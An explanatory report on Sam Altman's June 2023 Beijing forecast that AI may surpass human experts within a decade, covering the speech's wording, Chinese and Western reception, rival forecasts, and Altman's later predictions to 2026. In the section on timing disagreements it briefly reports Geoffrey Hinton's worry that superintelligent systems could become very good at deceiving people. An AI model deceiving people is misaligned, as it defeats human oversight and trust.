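# Sam Altman's June 2023 Beijing forecast of very powerful AI within a decade

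## What Altman said in Beijing in June 2023

On 10 June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the American company OpenAI, told a conference in Beijing by video link that AI systems could surpass human experts in nearly every field within about ten years. He made the forecast while urging researchers in the United States and China to work together on making such systems safe. Ten years from the speech is June 2033.

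The systems he was talking about are called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary, but AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Superintelligence means AI that is much more capable than the best human experts in nearly all fields. Alignment, the subject of the forum where Altman spoke, is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

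### The occasion

Altman was president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, from 2014 to 2019, and co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015, according to the biography in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. In *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, Bloomberg's report from the day of the speech, Zheng credited that release with starting an AI frenzy in China, even though ChatGPT was not available there. Chinese data and censorship rules had also long kept out Google's and Facebook's services.

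Altman's host was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory. Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) called it private, but that is true at most of its legal form, since China's science ministry and the Beijing city government support it, as Zheng noted. LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), an advance notice of the event, says BAAI was founded in November 2018 and lists Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xiaomi and ByteDance among its founders. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had named BAAI as one of three frontrunners in AI innovation. BAAI's yearly conference also had official standing. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* records that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, gave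 a keynote at the 2023 meeting.

Altman's Beijing talk was part of a world tour of more than 20 countries. He was in Seoul that weekend to meet South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*. Three days later he spoke at the Singapore Management University, where, SMU reported, he said one reason for travelling was to get out of the Silicon Valley bubble. In London at the end of May, he had said that OpenAI might pull out of the European Union if it enacted its proposed AI law, and EU regulators reacted badly. A couple of weeks later, he appeared by video in Beijing and called for common rules. These positions are consistent if the most important rules are those for systems nobody has built yet, which is roughly how he framed the speech.

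Relations between the US and Chinese governments were poor. In October 2022 the US had restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train large AI models. Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI reaches out to China for AI safety guidelines* lists speakers at the conference from Huawei, which was on a US blacklist, and from the speech-recognition firm iFlytek, which the US had sanctioned in 2019.

Altman opened a day-long forum on AI safety and alignment on the conference's second day. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, co-hosted and moderated the forum. *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of its newsletter, lists speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua and Peking University. The last speaker was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google and was warning about the technology. For this specialist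 audience, a forecast of AI that outperforms experts within a decade was less strange than it would have been at most industry events that year.

### The speech

Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) has the fullest outline of the talk but omits the ten-year forecast. The main source for the forecast and most of the direct quotations is Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

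Altman began with impressions from his tour. He then said that most of the world's attention had gone to the current problems of AI, which were serious but which he was confident people would solve. Turning to future systems, he predicted, according to Global Times, that in the next decade AGI systems may surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain", and that they could eventually exceed the collective productivity of some of the largest companies.

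He then said that AI would create shared wealth and make it possible to raise everyone's standard of living, but that "we must manage the risk together in order to get there." The forecast makes this argument urgent. If such powerful systems were fifty years away, governments could leave joint management to their successors. A difficult international agreement takes about ten years to negotiate and put into effect, so if the systems could arrive within a decade, talks would have to start soon. According to Zheng, Altman said that the stakes for global cooperation "have never been higher".

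Altman then made two proposals. The first was for countries to draw up international norms and standards through an inclusive process. According to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023), these were meant to put equal and uniform guardrails on the use of AGI in all countries. Uniformity matters because a developer who faces strict rules at home and knows that a foreign rival faces none has a reason to cut corners or lobby for weaker rules.

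The second proposal was to build trust between countries, in a verifiable way, that each was developing powerful systems safely. The quotation in Global Times has an ellipsis in place of the word "verifiable". *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023), a blog's copy of what appears to be a Global Times story from the day before, includes the word, as does Synced. The word turns a request for goodwill into a far larger one, for some means by which China could check American laboratories and the United States could check Chinese ones. Altman seems to have known this, since he added that he had "no illusions" that it would be easy.

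According to Global Times, Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example of how the world had come together to govern nuclear power. The IAEA is a UN-linked body whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. It is an encouraging precedent, but a fairly loose one. The press accounts do not report him telling the Beijing audience what an AI inspector would examine or who would have the right to send one.

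Altman called the international community of scientists and engineers a constructive starting point. He asked for mechanisms for researchers to share technical advances in AGI safety more widely while respecting intellectual property. This was the most practical item in the speech, since a laboratory can publish a safety method without waiting for a treaty. He offered OpenAI's alignment research as an example and said it had made the responses of GPT-4, then the company's newest model, better aligned with human values. He also pointed to research on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Such help would be needed if his forecast came true, because once a system is better than the experts in a field, they can no longer reliably check its work unaided.

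Altman was diplomatic about the rivalry between the two countries. He said great powers "may have their share of differences" but had found ways to cooperate on what mattered even in the most difficult times. He quoted the Chinese proverb about a journey of a thousand miles. He also said that China had some of the best AI talent in the world, and that aligning advanced AI was hard enough to need the best minds from everywhere. His praise implied that alignment was a scientific problem on which Chinese researchers could make progress that OpenAI would want to use. Science and Technology Daily adds that he hoped Chinese researchers would make "great contributions here".

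According to Synced, Altman made the remarks about Chinese talent in the question session after his speech, reportedly a conversation with BAAI's chair, Zhang Hongjiang. He also spoke there about the need to understand what users in different countries want from AI, and touched on open models, GPT-5 and robotics.

### How reliable the wording is

The forecast's wording is known from press reports, which disagree about its verb. Global Times wrote that AGI "may surpass" human expertise "in nearly every domain". The newspaper put only the last phrase in quotation marks, so "may" is its reporter's paraphrase. Science and Technology Daily paraphrased the whole sentence in a 29 June article, writing that AGI systems "will surpass" human expertise in almost every domain.

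Whether the forecast says "may" or "will" matters a great deal. Someone who thinks an outcome has a one-in-five chance can honestly say that it may happen. If human experts still lead in most fields in 2033, a forecast that used "may" will look less well judged, but it won't exactly have been wrong. One that used "will" would be wrong, so anyone who made it in June 2023 risked his credibility on its coming true by then.

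"May" has better support than "will". Global Times covered the event on the spot and used "may", as did the first-day story that the blog copied. The article with "will" came out almost three weeks later, and it is at least partly second-hand because its editor reused a Global Times interview with a Beijing researcher. It also has lines from the speech that are missing from the earlier stories, so its editor had another source, and that source could have had "will". More likely, somebody shortened a hedged sentence and dropped the hedge.

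Reports also differ on what Altman proposed. Synced has him stressing the importance of "API governance", uniform guidelines for "API usage" and trust in "powerful API systems". He evidently said "AGI", since MLex's *OpenAI CEO calls for China contribution in global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023) reports "AGI governance" at the same point, and Science and Technology Daily has "the use of AGI". An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one piece of software calls on another, and OpenAI sells access to its models through one. The error doesn't affect the forecast, but it makes Altman's call for international governance of a technology read as a call for international rules on an OpenAI product.

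Automatic transcription is probably to blame. The same Synced article quotes Hinton as worrying that bad actors will use AI for "manipulating electrodes", where he must have meant electorates, and it garbles Altman's remark about the difficulty of alignment until it has no meaning. Organisers or reporters were certainly working with rough transcripts at this conference. PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), a Chinese technology site's report on the talk by Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, includes a full text with a warning that it may not be verbatim, and ChatGPT appears there as "Chet, JVT". Global Times also quotes Altman as saying that the potential upside "isn't one", which he cannot have meant. The quotations in these reports are therefore good evidence of what Altman meant but weaker evidence of his exact words.

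That caution also applies to another version of the forecast, that "very powerful AI" would arrive within ten years. None of the press accounts above contains the phrase. It may come from the question session, which reporters covered only partly, perhaps from an answer about how far off AGI was. If Altman did say it there, it was a weaker claim than the one in his speech, which compared AI with human experts. "Very powerful" sets no such standard, and by some standards GPT-4 was already very powerful.

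### The OpenAI post of May 2023

A short OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence*, is a better check on the wording than any of the newspapers. Altman and two fellow co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote it, and OpenAI published it less than three weeks before the speech. They called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations of the day.

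| | Global Times on the speech | Science and Technology Daily on the speech | OpenAI's May post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "may" | "will" | "conceivable" |
| Skill | above human expertise in nearly every domain | above human expertise in almost every domain | above expert level in most domains |
| Output | could exceed that of some of the largest companies | no mention | equal to that of one of the largest companies |
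| Date | next decade for skill, "eventually" for output | next decade | ten years for both |

The post and the speech both use a ten-year period, compare AI with human experts and compare it with a very large company. The company comparison is an unusual way to measure AI, so Altman was almost certainly reworking the post for a Chinese audience. This is evidence that he said "may" rather than "will", because he had signed a post that used the word "conceivable" less than three weeks earlier, and the reports of the speech contain no reason for him to have become more confident.

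The speech's "nearly every domain" is a wider claim than the post's "most domains". A system that beat experts in six fields out of ten would fit the post's forecast but fall well short of the speech's. The forecast of output in the speech is also larger, but its timing is vaguer because of the word "eventually". It would be unwise to rely heavily on either difference, because reporters and transcription software recorded the rest of his sentences loosely.

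The vocabulary also changed. In May the three founders called this outcome superintelligence, which they distinguished from AGI as far more capable. Brockman kept to that usage on a San Francisco stage a few days later, saying in Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023) that it was time to think beyond general intelligence to "what we call super intelligence". The Beijing reports use "AGI" for the same outcome. The description is more reliable than the label, because under the definitions above a system that surpasses experts in nearly every domain has gone past AGI and is at least close to superintelligence.

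In the post, Altman and his co-founders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. For any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, the agency would have authority to inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers were meeting safety standards. As far as the reports show, Altman made the IAEA comparison in Beijing without describing these powers.

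### What the forecast commits him to

In its best-supported form, the forecast has a date, June 2033, and a high level of skill. Altman compared AI with human expertise, so a system that matched an ordinary person at most tasks would not meet that level, and neither would one that beat specialists in only a few fields, such as programming and mathematics. The forecast also includes output on the scale of some of the largest companies in the world, but in the Global Times version only the skill level clearly falls within the ten years.

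Altman gave no probability. "May" and "conceivable" are both compatible with anything from a modest chance to near certainty, so he can fairly claim to have foreseen such systems if they arrive by 2033, and fairly reply that he only called them possible if they do not. He can still be credited or faulted for treating the possibility as serious enough to organise international policy around.

Altman also did not say which fields count as domains. "Expertise" suggests knowledge work, which clearly includes most of what a lawyer or an economist does. But the expertise of a surgeon or an electrician is partly manual. If their fields count, the forecast requires capable robots as well as software, and is much harder to fulfil. Otherwise, "nearly every domain" covers a smaller share of human work than it appears to.

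Altman also did not say whether he was comparing AI with experts on exams or at work. A system can beat experts on an exam and still be worse at their job, where tasks are ill-defined and early mistakes can spoil later work. Nor did he say whether he meant a typical professional or the best in the world. The comparison with a large company is also ambiguous. Walmart is among the largest by number of employees and Apple by market value, but an AI system that did the work of Walmart's staff would be different from one that earned Apple's profits. It is also unclear whether a single system has to produce as much as a large company or whether the combined output of all AI systems would count, which would be a much lower bar.

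## How the talk was received in China and the West

### What the press reported

Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) opens with Altman saying that China should play a key role in shaping guardrails for AI, then turns to the technological rivalry between the United States and China. It does not mention his forecast of very powerful AI within ten years. Two Chinese state newspapers, Global Times and Science and Technology Daily, did report the forecast.

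China's state newspapers reported the forecast, but Bloomberg and some commercial outlets in China did not. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, ran Bloomberg's story under the same title on the day of the speech. *OpenAI CEO*, Li's article for the Chinese technology news service JW Insights, repeated the story's first sentence almost word for word. Synced wrote its own account of the talk and also left out the forecast. The Wall Street Journal's coverage is harder to classify. ETCentric's summary of the Journal's report mentioned Altman's praise for Chinese researchers but not the forecast, though ETCentric could have dropped it for brevity.

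Editors had a sound reason to emphasize Altman's appeal over his forecast. OpenAI had already published the ten-year estimate in May, so the news in June was that the head of the leading American AI company was asking China for help. Without the forecast, though, the appeal reads like a goodwill gesture or an attempt to win over a market that OpenAI did not serve.

The forecast also suited the state newspapers. Global Times put it near the top of a story that later presented "decoupling", the American effort to separate the two countries' technology industries, as an obstacle to cooperation on AI. That obstacle looks worse if very capable systems will arrive soon. Both newspapers' articles are in English, so they are better evidence of what Chinese state editors wanted foreigners to read than of what people in China heard.

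### Reactions in China

Global Times and Synced both report resounding applause in the hall when Altman appeared on the big screen. The applause welcomed a famous man and is weak evidence of what the audience thought of his forecast. Tech Wire Asia found the cheers interesting because ChatGPT was not officially available in China. But the audience was generous with its applause. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, describes loud cheers the day before for Yann LeCun of Meta, after Huang Tiejun, BAAI's director, announced that LeCun was speaking live from France at four in the morning.

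The government took part in the conference but, as far as the reports show, did not respond to Altman. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* lists a deputy mayor of Beijing and Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister, as opening speakers. According to CSIS, Wu suggested that ChatGPT would bring about a new industrial revolution, with large effects on labour and production. He rated the technology highly, but he was talking about economic growth, and he spoke a day before Altman.

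A researcher surnamed Zhang, who attended the event, told Global Times that it had reaffirmed his belief that science knows no boundaries. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that regulation was urgent but that geopolitical tension would make an international rule hard to agree on, though cooperation might be possible in some areas. He called breakthroughs in large models a matter of "the life and death" of human society and urged some nations to give up their "high walls".

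Later that month, Science and Technology Daily printed a version of Wang's remark that added blame, saying cooperation is hard because "some in the U.S." are hyping a China threat. The newspaper credits Global Times for the quotation, so Wang may have said both things in one interview, or an editor may have made his remark more pointed. In either version his doubt is about politics, and it was reasonable because Altman was asking for mutual verification eight months after Washington had cut off China's supply of advanced chips.

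Huang, Altman's host, told Science and Technology Daily that controlling AI was a big challenge but that this "doesn't mean people can't manage AI". He argued that humans are unpredictable intelligent systems too, and that ethics, laws and regulations have worked on them. The analogy holds for AI that is about as capable as the people policing it, but it is much weaker for the systems in Altman's forecast, because human law has never had to restrain anyone who was better than every judge, detective and engineer at their own work. Hinton said in his closing talk that he knew of no case in which less intelligent things controlled much more intelligent ones.

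Huang took the risks seriously, though. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his interest in machines that surpass the human brain to a 2015 article. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI. In 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop developing models larger than GPT-4 for six months. OpenAI was the most obvious addressee, so Altman's host had in effect asked Altman's company to pause its main work. By mid-2025 Huang preferred stronger defences to slower progress, saying that one should build better shields rather than blunt the spear. Logogram notes that BAAI itself has not produced much safety research.

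Chinese experts rarely contradict the Communist Party in public, so it is fair to ask how far to trust such statements. Logogram argues that these experts have considerable leeway where the leadership has not settled its view, and that they are unlikely to be performing for foreigners, because most of what they say about AI risk is in Chinese and for Chinese audiences. This supports taking Huang's long record seriously more than it supports trusting a single quotation in an English-language state newspaper.

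Suspicion of AI companies came up at the forum that Altman opened, where Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, discussed safety with Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports Yao's warning that the owners of machines may want to change other people's behaviour and may hide that intention inside complicated programs. He wanted a consensus on governance before anyone built AGI and before an arms race began. Russell's greatest concern was competition among technology companies that had said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risks. Neither man blamed OpenAI by name in the published remarks, but Russell's description plainly fitted the company.

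Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired BAAI at the time of the speech, continued to argue for international collaboration. A year later, the Financial Times' *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024) described him as a leading Chinese advocate of AI safeguards who considers such collaboration key.

### Reactions in the West

Western specialists in China or technology mostly liked the speech. Trivium China's *The better AI angels of our nature* (2023) took it as a sign that technology leaders on both sides of the Pacific wanted more cooperation on AI. Tech Wire Asia said Altman was "choosing engagement" while his government was using sanctions.

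Xu was more interested in the host, BAAI, than in Altman. Working in the Obama White House had taught him to value what he calls convening power, an institution's ability to get everyone who matters on an issue into one room, even if they dislike each other. He agreed with the common view that Chinese language models lagged behind American ones, but he thought BAAI's convening power gave China more influence over AI rules than Western policymakers realised. BAAI had attracted four Turing Award winners, Altman, and co-founders of Anthropic and Midjourney. All the speakers appeared in person or live by video, although BAAI would have accepted recordings.

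The guest list is good evidence of BAAI's prestige among scientists, but weaker evidence of its influence over rules. Speaking by live video required only an hour and some lost sleep, and nobody who did so could commit a government to anything. Xu himself said that the White House could summon the same people.

The conservative American site HotAir was hostile. Its article *OpenAI CEO pushes for "global cooperation" with CCP on AI* (2023) said that Altman was seeking "knowledge sharing" with a major geopolitical adversary and that his partners would include the Chinese Communist Party. This misstates his proposal, which asked researchers, not parties or governments, to share more, and only about safety. HotAir took its summary of his position from a Bloomberg story that mentions China's "key role" in its first sentence but omits both limits.

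But the worry behind the article has some basis. BAAI depends on the state, and Huawei, which the United States has blacklisted, sent speakers to BAAI's conference. An American laboratory that shares a useful method with Chinese academics can't count on keeping it from the Chinese state.

### Safety, secrets and rules without China

Sharing safety knowledge sometimes reveals very little about how to build more capable AI, so HotAir's worry is not always decisive. A commentary in China-US Focus proposes that China and the United States cross-benchmark their systems to find dangerous features before a conflict exposes them, and that they jointly track AI agents released by terrorists and other malicious groups. A laboratory can describe a test for dangerous behaviour, or warn of an attack it has seen, without explaining how to train a better model.

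Alignment research is harder to separate from work that improves the product. The kind of training used to align GPT-4, Altman's own example, also makes a model follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. A Chinese company that learned the method would get a product that was both safer and better. Verification is also difficult because an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory is training its models safely will probably also see things the laboratory wants to keep from competitors.

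Altman's critics would have had a stronger case against something else he said that day. According to Bloomberg, he told the conference that OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models as part of its safety efforts, without naming a model or a date. Anyone, in China or elsewhere, can run and adapt a published model, so releasing one shares far more capability than publishing a paper on alignment. BAAI also made its models available to developers abroad by openly releasing WuDao 3.0 at the conference, although China Policy pointed out that it did not publish the data it had used to train the language models.

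Xu argued that these drawbacks were worth accepting because no serious supporter of a global framework could expect it to work without China. This is too strong for many rules, since a country can ban AI-generated fraud or make hospitals test diagnostic software whatever China does. His point does apply to the most capable systems, because one reckless developer anywhere could endanger everyone.

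Even if the United States stayed ahead, its rules alone might not be enough. ETCentric reported that the Wall Street Journal put China one to two years behind in generative AI, a short delay compared with Altman's ten years. American rules could govern the first system to surpass human experts, but a Chinese laboratory outside those rules might have its own a year or two later. Chip restrictions might lengthen the gap, but nobody in 2023 could say by how much.

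Restricting chips and talking about safety are also compatible. Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser when Washington imposed the restrictions, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that neither country should race ahead without talking to the other about the dangers.

China's participation in talks would not guarantee rules either. According to an essay from CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, scientists keep identifying shared risks at conferences, only for fierce competition to resume as soon as the panels end. The essay's explanation is that the dangers of nuclear weapons, such as blast and fallout, can be measured, while the dangers of AI are still open to definition, and countries compete to define them. This is a serious problem for Altman's comparison with the IAEA. Nuclear inspectors know to look for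 uranium and plutonium, but the US and Chinese governments would have to agree on what counts as dangerous before AI inspectors could start.

### Disagreement over timing

Other speakers at the conference had very different views on how close such systems were. LeCun spoke on 9 June, the day before Altman, so he was not replying to Altman's forecast. According to PingWest's rough transcript, he said that "we are nowhere near reaching human level intelligence". He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while fully reliable self-driving cars still did not exist. He added that AI could pass law exams, but no robot could clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher.

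LeCun also had a mathematical argument against large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each new token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that these errors are independent. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If *e* is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer has only about a 37% chance of being correct. LeCun thought this flaw could not be fixed and predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use such models.

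The argument depends on errors being independent and permanent. If a model can correct an error a few lines later, a wrong token no longer ruins the answer and the formula does not apply. LeCun's deadline of June 2028 falls halfway through the decade in Altman's forecast.

The two forecasts conflict less than the quotations suggest. "Nowhere near" described AI in 2023, and LeCun gave no date for human-level intelligence. He proposed a different design, in which a system predicts the consequences of its actions and plans accordingly, and he expected it to take "quite a long time" to get working. His main disagreement with Altman was over what to do in the meantime. LeCun compared making superintelligence safe with asking an engineer in 1930 to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He thought careful engineering would solve the problem once a design existed. If he was right,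 international inspectors would have had little to examine yet.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped organise the pause letter, spoke directly after LeCun and with far more urgency. He said that most AI researchers had recently expected AGI to take decades, and that many of his colleagues now wondered whether it would come within a year or two. He played a clip of Altman saying that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", so the Beijing audience heard Altman's fears a day before his forecast. Tegmark drew hope from such fears. He argued that once both powers believe uncontrolled AI would kill everyone, an arms race becomes a "suicide race" that neither has a reason to win. But a government that found LeCun more convincing would still have reason to compete.

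Hinton's view was closer to Altman's than LeCun's was. According to Synced, Hinton said that superintelligence "may happen much faster than I used to think", and that he worried most about such systems becoming very good at deceiving people. Synced does not report him giving a date or mentioning Altman's forecast. Russell said that AGI did not yet exist and that language models were only one piece of a puzzle whose final shape nobody knew.

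Logogram finds that Huang has put AGI at around 2045 fairly consistently, from his 2015 article to a 2024 talk in which he said that in 20 years AI would be able to do anything humans can. His date is about twelve years after the end of Altman's ten-year forecast.

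## Altman's later forecasts and AI progress to 2026

Altman has kept making forecasts since Beijing, in essays, speeches and interviews, and several of his dates have passed. Some forecasts are about superintelligence, some about AGI, and some about narrower things such as robots or research assistants, so a later forecast with an earlier date is not always bolder than his 2023 forecast.

### The forecasts in order

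Altman's best-known later forecast comes from his essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024), published on 23 September. He wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)" and that it might take longer. From that day, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 4,000 in September 2035. The ten years of the Beijing forecast end in June 2033, after about 3,180 days. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a dated list of such statements, treats the essay as a shortening of Altman's estimate, which is correct if "a few" means two or three, but not if it means four. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, allowed for as many as 5,000 days, which would end in 2038.

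Altman wrote in *Reflections* in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he gave no date for building it. He said that AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. Later that month, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, he told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, Fortune (2025) reported.

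*The Gentle Singularity* came out on 10 June 2025, two years to the day after the Beijing speech. In it, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". He said that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, systems that produce novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027.

That September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models that could do things people cannot. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* that some of Altman's rivals had made bolder forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to beat people "in almost everything" by 2027.

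OpenAI set its most checkable targets in a livestream on 28 October 2025, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said they aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman warned that "we may be totally wrong" and said OpenAI had badly missed goals before. Six weeks later, he sounded far more confident about a longer timeline, writing in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that the company was "almost certain" to build superintelligence within another ten years.

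In Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he called this an extraordinary statement that could be wrong. The 2028 forecast would be hard to disprove because there is no unit for measuring intellectual capacity.

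His interviews later in 2026 had fewer dates. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (2026), Podcast Alpha's notes on a July interview, covers computing power, which he said OpenAI had "badly undershot". In August he told TIME he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of the year, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. In September he told Axios models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". On a podcast released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, pointed out that the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date. On the same podcast, Altman said he could no longer confidently predict even 2029, according to a Chinese transcript on the Phoenix news site.

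| Date | What Altman forecast | Hedge | Implied deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AI better than experts in nearly every domain | "may" | June 2033 |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | "possible", may take longer | March 2030 to September 2035, for 2,000 to 4,000 days |
| January 2025 | AI agents in the workforce | "may" | End of 2025 |
| June 2025 | Novel insights; robots at work in the real world | "likely"; "may" | 2026; 2027 |
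| September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | "very surprised" if not | 2030 |
| October 2025 | AI research intern; automated AI researcher | "plausible" | September 2026; March 2028 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | "almost certain" | December 2035 |
| February 2026 | Early superintelligence; most intellectual capacity in data centres | "may"; "could" | About early 2028; end of 2028 |
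| August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | "expects" | End of 2026 |

### Dates, confidence and targets

Altman's forecasts have changed more in confidence than in timing. In May 2023 he and his co-founders called AI beyond expert level "conceivable" within ten years. By December 2025 he was almost certain of superintelligence by 2035, a deadline two and a half years later.

Altman's Delhi date of 2028 is compatible with 2035, although it looks like a sharp move forward. He thinks 2028 is roughly the earliest realistic date, and he would be astonished not to have succeeded by 2035. He has not said by what date he thinks superintelligence is as likely as not, which would be the most useful date to compare with the Beijing forecast.

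Altman's target has changed too. In Beijing he compared AI with human experts, field by field. TIME noted that OpenAI has historically defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". That definition requires less skill than the Beijing forecast, since most work does not need an expert, but more independence. The superintelligence he described in Delhi would eventually run a major company better than any executive and do better research than the best scientists. That is a higher standard than the one he used in Beijing, although the word "eventually" allows a weaker system to count as an early version.

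Altman has also made AGI sound less momentous as it has come closer. TIME reported that in December 2024 he said AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and matter much less, and that superintelligence would still be a long way beyond it. In the October 2025 livestream he called the term "hugely overloaded" and said it was more useful to set a date for an automated researcher and define what that meant. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he accepted a definition close to OpenAI's old one but considered arguing over whether AI had met it a distraction. His co-founder Greg Brockman had already welcomed people to "the AGI era" when OpenAI released its Astra model that month.

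People define AGI differently, so there is a decent case for dropping the term. For the same reason, an OpenAI announcement of AGI in December 2026 or later would not settle the Beijing forecast.

### Forecasts that have come due

Altman's June 2025 claim that agents had arrived was premature, since they changed OpenAI's own work mainly in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of that year, and before June the agents' total running time was below the researchers' working time. Agents had not transformed OpenAI by the end of 2025, so they are unlikely to have transformed other companies by then.

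Altman was too cautious about scientific discovery. In October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-5 offered the first glimmer of AI doing new science, in "very tiny things". In the livestream that month, he thought small discoveries were plausible in 2026 and medium or larger ones by 2028. By September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Altman told Fortune he had not expected it so soon.

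OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the research-intern target. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Both figures measure effort rather than results. OpenAI also reported that success rates had generally risen since January, but that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

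Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The objection is fair, though OpenAI was frank about the weak spots. Human interns also need steering. According to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors*, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had said in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. OpenAI probably met the target as it had modestly defined it. The automated researcher is a much harder target, because it would have to deliver large projects without that steering.

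In the question session in Beijing, Altman said that GPT-5 would not come anytime soon. OpenAI released it 26 months later, in August 2025. The Singju Post (2025) has an interview with him about the model, dated 8 August. At the same session he also promised more open models, and in August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language models since 2019 that anyone could download and run. He kept that promise slowly and only for smaller systems. In the October livestream, he said that OpenAI might someday release GPT-4 openly as a museum piece.

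The third remark was about returning to robotics, which OpenAI had dropped after GPT-3. The company has at least resumed planning for it. Altman said in the livestream that OpenAI would have to redirect its thinking on robotics towards building data centres. A year later, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), he was still describing how robots would help with future data centres.

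### Expert skill

AI has gone furthest past human experts in mathematics. According to Digital Watch, Altman said in Delhi that systems that had struggled with high-school mathematics a little over a year earlier could now do research-level work. Within seven months OpenAI had the Navier–Stokes result, on a problem that specialists had failed to solve despite the prize offered for solving it.

Part of the advantage comes from the number of agents. On the December podcast, according to the Phoenix transcript, Altman described swarms of ten thousand agents working on a single problem. He said they need no leader, do not care who gets the credit, and drop an idea as soon as a better one turns up, which no human team could do.

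Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a computer can check a proof. A model can therefore practise on a vast number of problems and get reliable feedback. Legal strategies and business plans can't be checked this way, and it may take years to learn whether they worked. Pachocki said in March 2026 that OpenAI was extending this kind of training beyond easily verified domains, which implies that it had started with those.

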